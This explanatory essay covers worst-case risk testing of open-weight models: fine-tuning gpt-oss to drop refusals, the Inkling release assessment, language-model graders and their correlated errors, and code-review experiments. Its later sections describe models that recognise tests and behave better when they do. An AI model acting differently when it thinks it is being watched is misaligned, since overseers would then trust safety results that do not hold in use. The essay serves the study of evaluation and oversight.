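Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous somebody else could make them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the larger model for harm. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

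They began by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests, which reduced its refusal rate almost to zero with little loss of general ability. They then trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, using practice problems and tools such as a web browser. They did not publish these versions.

The researchers compared the results with those of three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and of o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level. A model reaches that level in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats.

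In OpenAI's own biology tests, the fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on one test and lower on the rest. It was generally the most capable of the open-weight models, though on most tests an existing open model matched or nearly matched the score gpt-oss had before the harmful training. The extra training made little difference to hacking ability. No model completed any of the five simulated network attacks without hints. On professional-level hacking puzzles, the researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker might manage that many on a private copy of the target software, but would risk discovery on a live system.

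OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached the High level in either field, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The company published the weights.

### What the worst-case tests left out

A fine-tuning study that finds no danger, like a red team that finds none, cannot rule out that a more skilled attacker would succeed. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that their training datasets were fairly small and their tools simple. They had filtered hazardous material out of the model's original training data and did not test the effect of putting it back. They left out self-improvement, a third risk that OpenAI tracks, because they thought the model was far from high capability in that area.

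The comparison with other open models was also uneven, because the researchers did not fine-tune those models for harm. They therefore underestimated what an attacker could already do with them. This overstated how much risk gpt-oss added, which is an error on the side of caution.

A bigger problem is using existing models as the standard. If, hypothetically, each new open model were 3% more capable than the best one before it, each release would add little, but twelve releases would raise capability by 43%. Wallace and colleagues raised this concern themselves and recommended that developers also consider the absolute level of risk.

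METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models, reviewed the plan for the study. OpenAI limited the review to suggestions it could carry out within 14 working days. METR made 17 recommendations and OpenAI adopted nine, at least partly addressing all six that METR considered most urgent. The review did not cover whether publishing the weights was a good idea, nor did it cover actors with more resources than the imagined attacker, such as a biology company that retrains the model heavily and publishes the improved weights for others to build on.

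METR was least satisfied with the definition of High. OpenAI told METR that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but did not reveal them or explain how it chose them. Outsiders can check that the fine-tuned model scored below o3 on most tests, but not how far either model was from the thresholds. METR did the review under a nondisclosure agreement and removed one reference to an unpublished draft at OpenAI's request, but reported that its conclusions had not changed.

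### Inkling, a year later

The closest 2026 equivalent is the assessment of Inkling and Inkling-Small, two open-weight models from the American company Thinking Machines Lab. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes internal tests, a fine-tuning study of worst-case capabilities, and tests by four outside organisations. For example, FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous knowledge of weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. The company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models.

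That finding is comparative, so the objection about many small steps applies here too. The company accepts that staying behind the most dangerous models is "important but not sufficient", and says it also considered whether Inkling would make harmful capabilities easier to use.

The company favours releasing future models in stages, first giving a small group monitored access and later letting users fine-tune a model that stays on the provider's machines. The provider can still withdraw access at these stages. The scheme resembles adding driverless cars to a fleet as safe miles accumulate, except that the provider can no longer stop the model's use after the last stage. The company has not yet decided what evidence would justify moving from one stage to the next.

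The results for Inkling-Small also show how much a model's apparent safety depends on the choice of test. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026), ten models score between 97% and 99% on StrongREJECT, a test of responses to harmful requests. On the adversarial part of another test, FORTRESS, the same ten range from 32% to 91%. DeepSeek V4 Flash scores 97.4% on the first and 32.0% on the second, and Inkling-Small scores 98.4% and 71.6%. The StrongREJECT results alone would make the ten models seem almost equally safe.

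### How a language model marks an answer

Scale AI's *Fortress* describes the FORTRESS test, for which experts wrote more than 1,000 prompts designed to get dangerous help from a model and paired each with a harmless prompt on a similar subject. After the tested model answers them, a panel of other language models marks its answers to the dangerous prompts against a list of criteria written for each prompt.

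The test includes harmless prompts because a model that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score. One score measures how readily the model gives dangerous help, and another measures how often it refuses harmless requests. These scores correspond to an assessor's missed hazards and false alarms.

A language model used as an assessor usually receives a written standard and either the assessed model's answer or a *transcript* of everything that model wrote and did. The assessor returns a score or a label such as "safe" or "dangerous", often with reasons. Developers check how reliable the labels are by having people label a sample of the same transcripts and comparing the two sets of labels.

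The simplest comparison is the share of transcripts on which the assessor and the people agree, but this can be misleading. Suppose 20 transcripts in 1,000 are dangerous. An assessor that labels everything safe agrees with the people 98% of the time and misses all 20 dangerous ones. Developers need to measure separately how many dangerous transcripts an assessor misses and how many safe ones it flags.

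With those two rates they can correct the assessor's count:

true rate = (flagged rate − f) / (1 − m − f)

Here f is the share of safe transcripts that the assessor flags by mistake, and m is the share of dangerous ones that it misses. If it flags 3% of all transcripts, f is 2% and m is 20%, the true rate of dangerous behaviour is about 1.3%. If f is really 1%, the true rate is about 2.5%. An error of one percentage point in f therefore changes the estimate twofold. Measuring an f of about 2% to within one point, with 95% confidence, takes about 750 safe transcripts that people have labelled. (These rates are invented.)

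The correction holds only for transcripts like those in the sample. A new model may fail in ways that an older one never did, and the assessor's miss rate for those failures is unknown. The human labels can be wrong too. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that people who oversee AI systems can miss inaccurate outputs and introduce errors of their own.

### OpenAI's models as markers

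OpenAI used its own models to mark some of the tests of gpt-oss. GPT-4o marked the short answers in ProtocolQA, a test of finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, and a language model used detailed criteria to mark long answers about biological threats. OpenAI also used a language model to classify the hacking transcripts, and found that the fine-tuned model did not try to browse the web in 74% of them.

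METR considered ProtocolQA especially important because o3 had beaten the expert standard on the three other biology tests METR examined. Part of the case that these models were below the High level therefore depended on how accurately GPT-4o marked ProtocolQA. METR had asked for extra checks on the test, and OpenAI corrected an earlier version that had overestimated performance and reran all the models.

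Wallace and colleagues list the study's limitations, including noisy scores and the use of harmless tasks as stand-ins for harmful ones, but do not mention mistakes by the markers. Overmarking matters less in a test of dangerous ability than in a test of good behaviour, because it makes the model look more dangerous than it is. If GPT-4o also overmarked o3, the comparison between the two models could still be roughly accurate.

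### Judges that share the mistakes

A shared failure is particularly likely when the assessor and the assessed model have learned from similar text. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar two models' answers are after allowing for how accurate each one is. Their measure has the form

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

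where the expected agreement is what two unrelated models with the same accuracies would reach. Suppose two models each answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly. If they are unrelated, both will be right on 64% of questions and will choose the same wrong answer on about 1%, so they should agree on about 65%. If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.4. (The figures are invented, and the full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to every option.)

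Goel and colleagues had language models judge other models' answers. The judges tended to give higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy. Others had already found a narrower version of this effect, in which a model overrates its own answers. Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

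This weakens the common check of asking a second model the same question and investigating any disagreement. Suppose each model is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors were independent and random, both would give the same wrong answer on about 0.3% of four-option questions. Now suppose the second model is wrong on half of the questions that the first gets wrong, and they match on 60% of those. The check then misses an error on 3% of questions, nine times as many. (Only the 60% comes from the study.)

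### Models that review code

Kim and colleagues used models that are now old. Zietsman (2026) ran three small experiments in which newer models reviewed short pieces of code containing deliberate errors. Apart from neutral comments, the models received no description of what the code was supposed to do.

In the first experiment, Claude reviewed five pieces of code with textbook mistakes, five times each, and caught the mistake every time. In the second, the code broke a professional rule, such as how to divide an insurance premium over part of a year. Claude caught three of the five errors every time, missed a fourth once in five reviews, and never caught the fifth. The fifth was in a calculation of interest rates, where the code used a straight-line method but the bond market's convention requires a logarithmic one. In all five reviews of that code, Claude raised a different, less important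 concern and declared the code correct.

The third experiment used four reviewers from different companies, though Amazon Q runs on a version of Claude. The table gives the number of reviews, out of five, that caught each error:

| Rule that the code broke | Claude | Codex (OpenAI) | Gemini (Google) | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve fuel for aircraft | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Start of the day in the gas industry | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
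| Order of hospital diagnosis codes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Check digit in ship numbers | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Electricity charges | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The reviewers caught the errors in 57 of the 100 reviews. Codex and Amazon Q caught no errors that Claude missed, and Gemini caught one. Three of the four reviewers missed the fuel error, so a majority vote would have let it through.

The fuel code swapped the reserves for jet and piston aircraft, giving jets 45 minutes and piston aircraft 30. In every review, Claude presented the swapped figures as the international rule. If the same model had written the code, it might well have made this mistake and then approved it.

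Zietsman describes the results as directional rather than statistically significant. Claude and Codex missed the same two errors out of five, but two unrelated reviewers that each missed two would miss the same two by chance one time in ten. All the code contained a planted error, so the experiments did not measure how often the reviewers would raise false alarms about sound code. When Zietsman removed an unused line that hinted at the correct answer, Amazon Q's score on the gas-industry code fell from five to two. Gemini opened the files containing the correct rules in its first run, so Zietsman repeated the test without access to them.

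Zietsman also tested each piece of code against written examples of correct results, such as "page two of a ten-item list contains items six to ten". An ordinary program ran these checks and caught every error. Zietsman acknowledges that the comparison is unfair, because the person who wrote the examples knew where the errors were. But checks of this kind compare the code with something outside it, so they don't depend on what a language model has learned. Like the simple monitor in runtime assurance, they cover only written requirements.

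### Models that recognise a test

All these methods assume that the assessed model behaves in the test as it will in use. But tests often contain small clues that a language model can respond to, such as an invented company with an unlikely name or an unusually convenient opportunity to misbehave. If the model behaves better when these clues are present, the test overestimates how safe it will be in use. This may happen because training rewarded good behaviour more consistently in situations that look like tests, even if the model has no plan to deceive.

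Suppose a model does something dangerous in 1% of situations, but never in one that it recognises as a test. If it recognises none of 300 tests, it has only a 5% chance of passing them all. If it recognises 90% of them, only 30 tests count, and the chance of passing rises to 74%. If it recognises every test, it will pass any number of them. (These figures are invented.)

Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to tell tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts. Their score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing scores 0.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Both models and people did better when the transcript showed a model using tools to carry out a task instead of chatting, which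 is unfortunate because those tasks are closest to autonomous work.

Noticing a test unprompted is different from answering a direct question about a transcript. In its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported that the model mentioned the possibility of a test in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit. This probably underestimates how often the model recognized a test, since a model can respond to a clue without writing about it. The figure is also more than a year old, which is a long time in this field.

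One way to deal with this is to make tests more realistic, for example by building them from records of real use. If people and models can't tell the tests from real use, good behaviour in the tests becomes better evidence. Realism is harder for rare and serious situations, because few records of them exist.

Researchers can also examine the numbers that a model computes internally. Anthropic suppressed patterns of internal activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that accompanied test-like situations. Misbehaviour increased in some of the tests, which suggests that some of the good behaviour had depended on recognising the test. Examining internal activity is more informative than reading the model's written output alone, but it works only if the researchers have found the right patterns. Suppressing them may also disturb other parts of the model.

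Fine-tuning studies are probably less vulnerable to this problem when they measure what a model can do, because training that rewards high scores makes it difficult for a model to hide an ability by doing badly. These studies give much less assurance that the model will use the ability safely after release.

### What machine assessors are good for

The strongest reason to use language models as assessors is the number of transcripts to read. To show with 95% confidence that a model behaves dangerously less than once in 100,000 tasks, testers need about 300,000 transcripts without a failure. One person working full-time would need 25 years to read them at ten minutes each. Language models can read many transcripts at once and mark them all again when a developer changes the model or the standard.

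Language models can also reduce the work by screening transcripts and leaving the final judgment to people. If an assessor flags 1% of the 300,000 transcripts by mistake, people have 3,000 to read, which takes 500 hours. A false alarm at this stage only adds reading time, so developers can set a cautious threshold. Missed hazards remain a problem because nobody reads the transcripts that the assessor passes. If it misses a random fifth of dangerous transcripts, the testers need 375,000 transcripts instead of 300,000 to compensate, but no number of transcripts will reveal a kind of danger that it always misses.

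Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, argues that even a mediocre assessor can be useful. He was responding to researchers who judged language models unsafe for laboratory use because the models identified fewer than 70% of hazards. If a person misses 20% of hazards and a model misses 30%, he calculates that both will miss only 6%. The model helps even more when a tired person misses half the hazards, reducing the share missed to 15%. A model does not get tired or stop noticing a danger after seeing it every day for months.

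The 6% figure holds only if the person and the model make independent errors. A model that misses every hazard the person misses adds nothing. Radpour recognises that errors can become correlated, especially when people accept a model's advice without checking it. His argument is more convincing for pairing a person with a machine, which fail for different reasons, than for using one language model to check another, because language models make many of the same mistakes.

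Unlike tired people, models perform as well at the end of a long shift as at the start. But their consistency has a similar drawback, because repeating a review may not catch what the first one missed. In Zietsman's third experiment, each model gave the same result in all five reviews of each piece of code, except Amazon Q on one piece. Claude's five reviews of the aircraft fuel code were no better than one.
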